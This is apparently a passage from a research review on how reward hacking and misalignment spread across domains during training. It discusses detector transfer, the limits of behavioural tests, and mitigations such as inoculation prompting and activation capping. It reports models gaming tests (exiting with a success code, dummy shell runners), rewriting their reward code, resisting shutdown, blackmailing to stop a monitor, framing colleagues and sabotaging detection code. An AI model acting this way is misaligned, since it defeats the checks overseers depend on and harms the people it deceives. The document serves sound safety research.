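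The detectors take activations from the reward model, a separate network that scores answers during training, and estimate whether a high-scoring answer is genuine or exploits a flaw in the scoring. In a two-dimensional plot of these activations, exploitative answers from sycophancy and length bias occupy nearly the same region, while those from code gaming form their own cluster nearby. The detectors also transfer better between sycophancy and length bias, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.77, than to or from code gaming, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.62.

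Beigi and colleagues measured spillover by training a language model with reinforcement learning to exploit the reward in one domain, then testing it in all three. After training on code gaming, the sycophancy rate rose from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent. They describe code gaming as having the strongest effect on other domains. That is true of the final rates, but the rise from the starting rate is a better measure, because sycophancy was already common before training, which inflates every final rate on that test.

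The table gives this rise in percentage points, next to the detector's AUROC. The last column comes from another experiment, in which the researchers used the detector from one domain to lower the reward for suspicious answers during training in another. Hacking increased under ordinary training, and the column gives the share of that increase that the detector prevented, calculated from the paper's figures.

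| Trained on | Tested on | Detector AUROC | Rise in hacking | Increase prevented by detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Length bias | 0.77 | +27.1 | 85% |
| Length bias | Sycophancy | 0.75 | +5.6 | 84% |
| Code gaming | Sycophancy | 0.62 | +22.5 | 49% |
| Code gaming | Length bias | 0.59 | +23.3 | 51% |
| Sycophancy | Code gaming | 0.58 | +24.1 | 23% |
| Length bias | Code gaming | 0.55 | +18.4 | 17% |

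Training on sycophancy caused slightly larger rises than training on code gaming did. It also raised the rate of code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 per cent, so the spillover between these two domains is about equal in both directions. Code gaming does spread to and from the other domains even though detectors transfer poorly, but it does not spread unusually easily.

The largest and smallest rises in hacking both occur between sycophancy and length bias, the two domains with the best detector transfer. Across the six pairs, the ordinary correlation between AUROC and the rise is −0.27, and the rank correlation is +0.20. Six pairs are too few for either correlation to be reliable, and the data show no sign that detector transfer predicts spillover.

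The detector's AUROC failed to predict behaviour when training did not depend on the detector, but it predicts behaviour very well in the last column. This makes sense because the detector's output is part of the reward in that experiment. A new form of hacking is no longer worthwhile if the detector recognises it, but earns almost the same reward as before if the detector misses it.

Several features of the design limit the conclusion about spillover:

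- The detectors use activations from the reward model, while the hacking occurs in the language model. The two could represent the same domains differently, so the study doesn't test whether overlap inside the language model predicts its behaviour.
- The plot contains only exploitative answers. Honest code might form the same separate cluster simply because it is code.
- The starting rates come from a model without any reinforcement learning. A model trained on code tests that it could not cheat would be a better control, because reinforcement learning itself may raise sycophancy.
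- The detectors are neural networks with 25 to 50 million parameters. They may fail to transfer for the reasons that Yoo and Skapars found with much simpler probes, even if the domains share a signal.

The results also allow a rough version of the three-domain test described earlier for transfer of medical and financial advice. If the asymmetry came only from how strongly each domain spreads and how easily each one changes, the two directions of transfer between sycophancy and code gaming should differ by 16.6 points, but they differ by only 1.6. Whether this is evidence against all symmetric measures of overlap depends on the scale. After converting the rates to probits, the expected difference is 0.93 and the actual difference is 0.58, a much smaller gap that could be due to noise.

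### What behavioural tests miss

Measuring behaviour directly can still miss problems, because a test finds only what its questions bring out. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand has a 74 per cent chance of giving no bad answers on a test of 300 prompts. Repeating each question a few times helps less than one might expect. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if a model gives an answer 5 per cent of the time, five samples have a 77 per cent chance of missing it.

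Conditional behaviour is harder to find because adding more questions of the same kind will not reveal it. For example, a test without questions in code format would have underestimated the misbehaviour of the insecure-code models. Mahadik and Skapars cite evidence that models sometimes change their behaviour during evaluations. A narrow set of questions can also make a problem look worse than it is, as the eight questions in the insecure-code experiment did for GPT-4o.

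The judge's errors can distort the measured rate of bad answers. Suppose that 1 per cent of a model's answers are bad, and that the judge flags 90 per cent of these but also 2 per cent of the good ones. The measured rate will be 2.9 per cent, and about two thirds of the flagged answers will be good. Subtracting the rate for a matched control model removes most of this error, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both models. If harmful training also makes answers blunter, and the judge wrongly flags blunt answers more often, the subtraction will overstate transfer.

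These errors add noise to the behavioural score, which weakens its correlation with any predictor, including the probes. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the probe measures the wrong thing or that the behavioural test is unreliable. Repeating the test with new questions and a second judge gives an estimate of its reliability, and so of the highest correlation any predictor could have with the score.

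### Measuring both in the same models

A proper comparison would measure probe overlap and behavioural transfer in the same network. Researchers would train probes for each behaviour on the original model and record the Mahalanobis cosine and the transfer AUROC for every pair. To test influence on the output, they would add the mean difference for task A to the model's activations and measure the change in its answers on task B, for each pair. They would then measure T(A→B) by fine-tuning, with matched controls and questions fixed in advance.

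A study of n tasks has n(n − 1) ordered pairs, but estimating how strongly each task affects the others and how easily they affect it uses 2n − 1 degrees of freedom. Three tasks, as in the reward-hacking study, leave only one degree of freedom for testing whether a measure predicts anything specific to a pair, while ten tasks leave 71. Zhao and Zhong's study of subliminal learning comes closest to this design, but the traits it examines are harmless preferences.

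Repeating the ablations after fine-tuning would show whether training had made the model use a direction that it previously ignored.

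## How far unwanted behaviour transfers in practice

Transfer of unwanted behaviour is best documented for reward hacking, because reward hacking can arise in ordinary development. Developers train coding models by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic tests, and if a model can pass the tests without solving the task, training rewards it for doing so. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat in this way went on to deceive and sabotage, while in others they only cheated on more tests. These experiments compared behaviour before and after training, and were not designed to test whether overlap in the models' internal representations could have predicted the result.

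### From fooling tests to sabotage

Two teams showed in 2024 that unwanted behaviour learned on some tasks can transfer to others. In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Kei and colleagues found that models trained to exploit the scoring of some tasks also exploited the scoring of others. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious forms of cheating, beginning with political sycophancy. The model then occasionally rewrote the code that calculated its reward.

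In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate about a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of small, harmless tasks, many of them unrelated to computers. The trained models also cheated on more realistic tasks. Some, including GPT-4.1, became misaligned in ways that had nothing to do with cheating, such as resisting shutdown.

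*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes models trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. The tasks had three known loopholes, one of which was that a model could end the program with a success code before any test had run. Models that learned these hacks also cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share their developers' goals. When asked to write code for detecting reward hacking, one model tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

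In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. They gave some models a system prompt that described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. They trained others on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

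With the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved afterwards in four of the six tests. In the monitor test, a model could use blackmail to stop its developers installing a system that detects misalignment. In the colleague test, it could invent a rule breach by a human trader.

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Questions from the insecure-code study | Questions about alignment | Disrupting the monitor | Framing a colleague |
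|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

The averages imply rates of about zero on the other two tests. In the first 7B run, framing a colleague accounts for 84 per cent of the total. The two 7B runs used the same documents and tasks with different random seeds, yet their rates of framing a colleague are 26 points apart. A predictor based only on the starting model and the tasks would give the same forecast for both runs, so it could not explain that gap.

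These rates also overstate T(A→B), because misalignment rose in the controls too. A 7B model trained on the same tasks with the loopholes closed became slightly more misaligned. The documents raised misalignment in the 32B model before any reinforcement learning.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail, and described the available hacks in the prompt. Their misalignment score averages ten measures, eight from simulated conversations and two from versions of the monitor and colleague tests. Models that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to.

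Inoculation prompting, or telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, largely prevented the spread, as it had for MacDiarmid and colleagues. The models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had not learned to hack. This resembles the teaching control in the insecure-code study, where the requests also gave a harmless reason for the output. However, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in their models.

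### Cheating that stays with graded tasks

Another experiment in 2026 used only reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. Nobody told these models that loopholes existed, and the coding tasks required many different hacks. For example, GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. After training, both models tried to cheat more often in unfamiliar environments. But on the misalignment tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues, their rates of misaligned behaviour stayed at about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted the monitor, as it had before training.

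Even the cheating transferred unevenly to unfamiliar environments, where the models often tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped, missing others that would have worked. The researchers concluded that training had taught the models a set of techniques and only a weak general tendency to seek reward.

Qi and colleagues at Anthropic found a sharper limit on transfer in August 2026, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. They trained a version of Claude, "Hacker Opus", on the most flawed tasks they could find, and it cheated on benchmarks in inventive ways. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model. It refused to escape onto the internet or help with a terrorist plot, but would do both when the prompt said its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

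A forecast that gives one rate for "helping with a terrorist plot" would therefore be wrong in one of the two settings. The request shares only the grading with a coding exercise. This behaviour could still fit the closeness view if mentioning grading moves the request's activation towards those of the training tasks. Researchers could check this by measuring the distance between them in the original model, with and without the mention. The account in Astral Codex Ten covers only behaviour, so it does not include this measurement.

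### Why the results differ

The training method may account for part of the difference. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b both became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model imitate text it might never have written. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, so it may change the model's character less. But both MacDiarmid et al. and Jose and Stastny produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, so the method cannot be the whole explanation.

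The pattern more closely follows whether the models had been given descriptions of the hacks. In the reinforcement-learning experiments that produced the most misalignment, documents or prompts had already described the hacks, whereas Kimi and GPT-OSS found them unaided. A description may lead a model to treat all hacks as one kind of behaviour and to associate that behaviour with the villains in its training text. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments also differed in their models and tasks.

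Hacking in defiance of instructions does not seem to be enough to make a model broadly misaligned. Partway through the experiment with Kimi and GPT-OSS, the researchers added a prompt that forbade hacking and called it evil. Hacking fell for a while and then recovered, but results on the misalignment tests barely changed. The model had already learned to hack by then, so a prompt present from the start might have had more effect.

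The range of hacks also differed. Training with two or three tricks that work on any problem might produce a general tendency to cheat, whereas many specialised tricks might remain separate skills. In a mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL*, by contrast, more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about the reward itself, even if such reasoning was rare at the start. One possible reason is that reasoning about reward helps in every environment, while a specialised trick works in only one. Hacker Opus suggests how both could be true, since it pursued good grades without becoming generally malicious.

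Whether ordinary reinforcement learning makes models seek reward is also unsettled. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses synthetic documents to teach a model the preferences of its grader and of another authority, then measures whose preferences the model follows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied this test to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the reported effect. This was a small replication on one family of models, so the original finding may still hold for others.

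Most of the reinforcement learning also used code, while many of the misalignment tests are conversations or office tasks. If misbehaviour learned in code spreads less to chat, as the rewritten datasets described earlier suggest, some of these tests could have missed misalignment that the training caused. On the other hand, the published results may overstate how far misbehaviour transfers, because several attempts to induce misalignment through reward hacking reportedly failed and were never published.

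Tests also contain cues that can affect how models behave. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about how someone is testing or scoring them) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use. Test results may therefore be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating how often each will misbehave.

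### Changing what hacking means to a model

If a model becomes misaligned because it associates reward hacking with bad intentions, changing that association before reinforcement learning should keep the hacking from spreading to other behaviour. Jose and Stastny tried this with about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. They mixed these with an equal amount of ordinary text, trained Llama-3.3-70B on the mixture, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

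The documents appeared to work, as the model described reward hacking favourably, kept doing so when challenged in debate, applied the idea in related contexts and expressed more approval of its own hacks than before. Yet after learning to hack, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than every hacking model trained without them. Because the scores of the two groups, one of four runs and one of five, did not overlap, a one-sided permutation test gives a p-value of 1 in 126, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with groups of this size.

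Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the association between hacking and misalignment instead of breaking it. Models trained on the documents also started hacking earlier, which may have contributed. Each run had only 24 training steps, so these models spent more of them learning from successful hacks. Comparing the models after equal amounts of hacking would show how much this matters. The documents also raised misalignment on the monitor test before reinforcement learning began, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

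The same technique did create a new association. Other documents linked reward hacking with particular ethical positions, and models that later learned to hack adopted those positions. The contrast suggests that adding a link is easier than overriding one established in pretraining.

The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those* describes a similar success by a team led by Chloe Li. The team first trained one copy of a model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences by pro-American values, and another copy on documents that explained them by affordability. It then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured pro-American policies, and the second favoured accessible products in art and fashion.

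Li's team also used documents explaining a model's intended values to reduce harmful actions by AI agents facing shutdown. Average misalignment fell from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B and from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B. The team did not test whether these reductions persist through reinforcement learning, the stage at which Jose and Stastny's documents failed.

Both copies in the cheese experiment had identical task training data, so a predictor based only on the prompts and answers would wrongly predict the same transfer for both. A measure of activations could do better, but only if researchers took it after the model had read the documents. Earlier work had found that the internal representations of beliefs implanted by documents often resemble those of real knowledge. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny judged the implanted belief by the model's answers, and did not establish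 whether the model's internal representation of hacking had moved away from that of misalignment. Measuring both representations before reinforcement learning would show whether the distance between them could have predicted the failure that the answers did not predict.

### Whether kinds of misalignment move together

Most of these studies summarise misalignment in one average, which is reasonable to forecast only if its parts rise together. Domingues and colleagues tested whether they do with EMERGE, the benchmark mentioned earlier, which has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets using the same procedure. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with harmless answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on those prompts did not cause it by itself.

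The eight behaviours do not rise in fixed proportion, since models with nearly the same overall rate could still misbehave in different ways. The Olmo results above show this on a small scale, with a high rate of framing colleagues but low rates on other tests.

The eight behaviours may not be independent either. EMERGE scores a refusal as a good answer for dangerous content, abuse, hostility to humans and help with weapons of mass destruction, so a model could get worse on all four at once just by ceasing to refuse. The benchmark reports refusal rates separately, which helps to detect this. A study that correlates internal overlap with these scores should account for the change in refusal, or it may predict compliance instead of the transfer of unwanted behaviour.

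Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the variety in EMERGE may be due to chance. The difference between the two Olmo 7B runs shows how much a profile can change with the seed under reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning may be more stable, but only repeated runs would show how much of the variety is reproducible. The benchmark measures behaviour and doesn't include overlap scores, but its 104 combinations of model and dataset would be a good set for testing such scores.

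### Good behaviour also spreads

If transfer depends on shared structure, good behaviour should transfer as well. OpenAI added a small amount of training on good behaviour to a realistic reinforcement-learning process. This training used realistic conversations about health, education, law and other subjects to develop traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare.

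According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, compared with a baseline given the same amount of computation. If each result were an independent coin toss, about 26 or 27 improvements would be expected, and 44 would be extremely unlikely. However, results on related traits are not statistically independent, and the count does not measure how large the improvements were.

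The tests of separate domains are more informative about transfer. Training on health conversations alone improved results on reward hacking and deception, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. The second result fits a general change of character, as the single-direction view predicts, because it cannot come from learning more about medicine. It also fits Askin and colleagues' finding that behaviour spreads more easily across topics than across tasks, since the model may have faced similar decisions in each subject.

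After the training, hostile prompts also had much less effect than on the baseline, and harmful fine-tuning eroded the good traits less, while the model still followed helpful instructions. Anyone predicting unwanted transfer therefore has to consider earlier training, because the same harmful dataset can damage one version of a model more than another. These behavioural results do not show whether the good and bad traits share a direction, or whether good training changed a different part of the model that happens to suppress the bad behaviour.

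### A hacking direction taken from coding

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Qwen3.5-27B while it worked on coding problems with faulty tests. They had another model label the passages in which Qwen decided to hack and those in which it decided not to.

For hacking passages and for declining passages, researchers calculated how the average activation differed from the rest of the same transcript. They scaled the two directions to length one and subtracted one from the other. The subtraction mattered because the two directions had a cosine of 0.35, which places about two thirds of the hacking direction's squared length in the component it shares with declining. Both kinds of passage tend to occur when the model is about to stop thinking and act. If researchers compared uncorrected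 hacking directions from two tasks, much of the similarity might reflect only that the model was about to make a decision.

The intervention limits how far an activation can go in the hacking direction:

h → h − max(0, h·v − τ)v.

With a threshold τ of 5, capping reduces an activation's component along v from 8 to 5 but leaves a component of 4 unchanged. It disturbs ordinary reasoning less than steering does.

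Meek and colleagues report that the method reduced reward hacking in code with little loss of the model's abilities. Directions taken from coding also reduced reward hacking in tasks written in ordinary language, which is good evidence that the two kinds of hacking share part of the model's computation. This result concerns the transfer of an intervention, not T(A→B), because nobody trained the model on one kind of hacking and measured the other. It also doesn't show that the direction represents dishonesty in general. For that, capping would also have to reduce lying in conversations where there is no score to gain.

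A natural next step would be to find this direction in the original model, train the model on coding hacks, and test whether how far it moves along the direction predicts hacking in language tasks and misalignment elsewhere. Hacker Opus suggests that this would predict the hacking better than the misalignment.

### Training pressure as a predictor

Another way to predict transfer is to look at which behaviours the training rewards, without considering geometry. In Redwood Research's qualitative account, training favours a pattern of thought to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern reinforced, and the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was initially.

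Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework that aims to explain why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning by dividing the change among the training pressures that caused it. A developer who knew which pressure increased a bad trait could correct that pressure. Apollo Research says it verified the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. Such a check can show that the framework accounts for past changes, but predicting the outcome of a new training run is a harder test.

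Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out the mathematics of a closely related idea. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer, for instance 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if not, and let T be the model's average of s. Let ω be the probability of an answer after a training update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait is then

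ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Biologists use the Price equation to describe how a trait changes under natural selection. Its covariance term is positive when answers with the trait tend to gain probability. A trait that isn't useful can still spread if it occurs together with one that is, which Soubki and colleagues call "hitchhiking".

Suppose that 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with the user and are correct, 20 per cent agree and are wrong, 10 per cent disagree and are correct, and 30 per cent disagree and are wrong. Training rewards only correctness, and one update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. The share of answers that agree with the user rises from 60 to 64 per cent (48 plus 16), even though agreement itself is not rewarded. The share would have stayed at 60 per cent if only half of the agreeing answers had been correct, the same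 proportion as among all answers.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and the reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. Across runs, hints were correct between 10 and 90 per cent of the time. When they were correct at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the evaluation. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is far better than a guess, so the reward indirectly favoured sycophancy. The sum of the covariances over the updates closely matched the measured rise in sycophancy.

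That agreement is expected, because the equation is exact by definition for a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and answer. Any mismatch must come from sampling or numerical error. The experiment shows that researchers can estimate the terms from a manageable number of answers, but they still can't use the equation to predict the rise, because calculating ω requires the updated model.

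Traits measured from a model's activations need a second term, because training can change the activations for the same answer. Soubki and colleagues avoided the need for this term in their own test by training only the layers after the one they measured, so the activations they measured for a given answer stayed the same.

A forecast would have to replace ω with something available before the update. If an update changed each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward R was above average, ω would be 1 + η(R − R̄), where η is the step size and R̄ is the average reward. The change would then be η × Cov(R, s). In the example, η is 0.4 and the covariance between reward and agreement is 0.1, so the rise is again 4 percentage points. Researchers could estimate this covariance by sampling answers from the original model, without any training.

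This works best for traits that already show up on the training tasks, such as agreement with hints. A coding exercise gives a model no opportunity to frame a colleague, so nothing in the training samples shows how reward varies with that behaviour. The equation still holds on the prompts used to test it, but ω there depends on how training on other prompts has changed the shared weights. For one small step,

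log ω(b) ≈ η × Σₐ Aₐ K(a, b),

where b is an answer to a test prompt, the sum runs over the training answers, Aₐ is how much better than average answer a scored, and K(a, b) is the tangent kernel from earlier, computed here for the answers' log-probabilities. Training pressure determines the first factor and internal geometry the second. For misbehaviour that the training tasks never give a model the chance to show, a forecast would need both.
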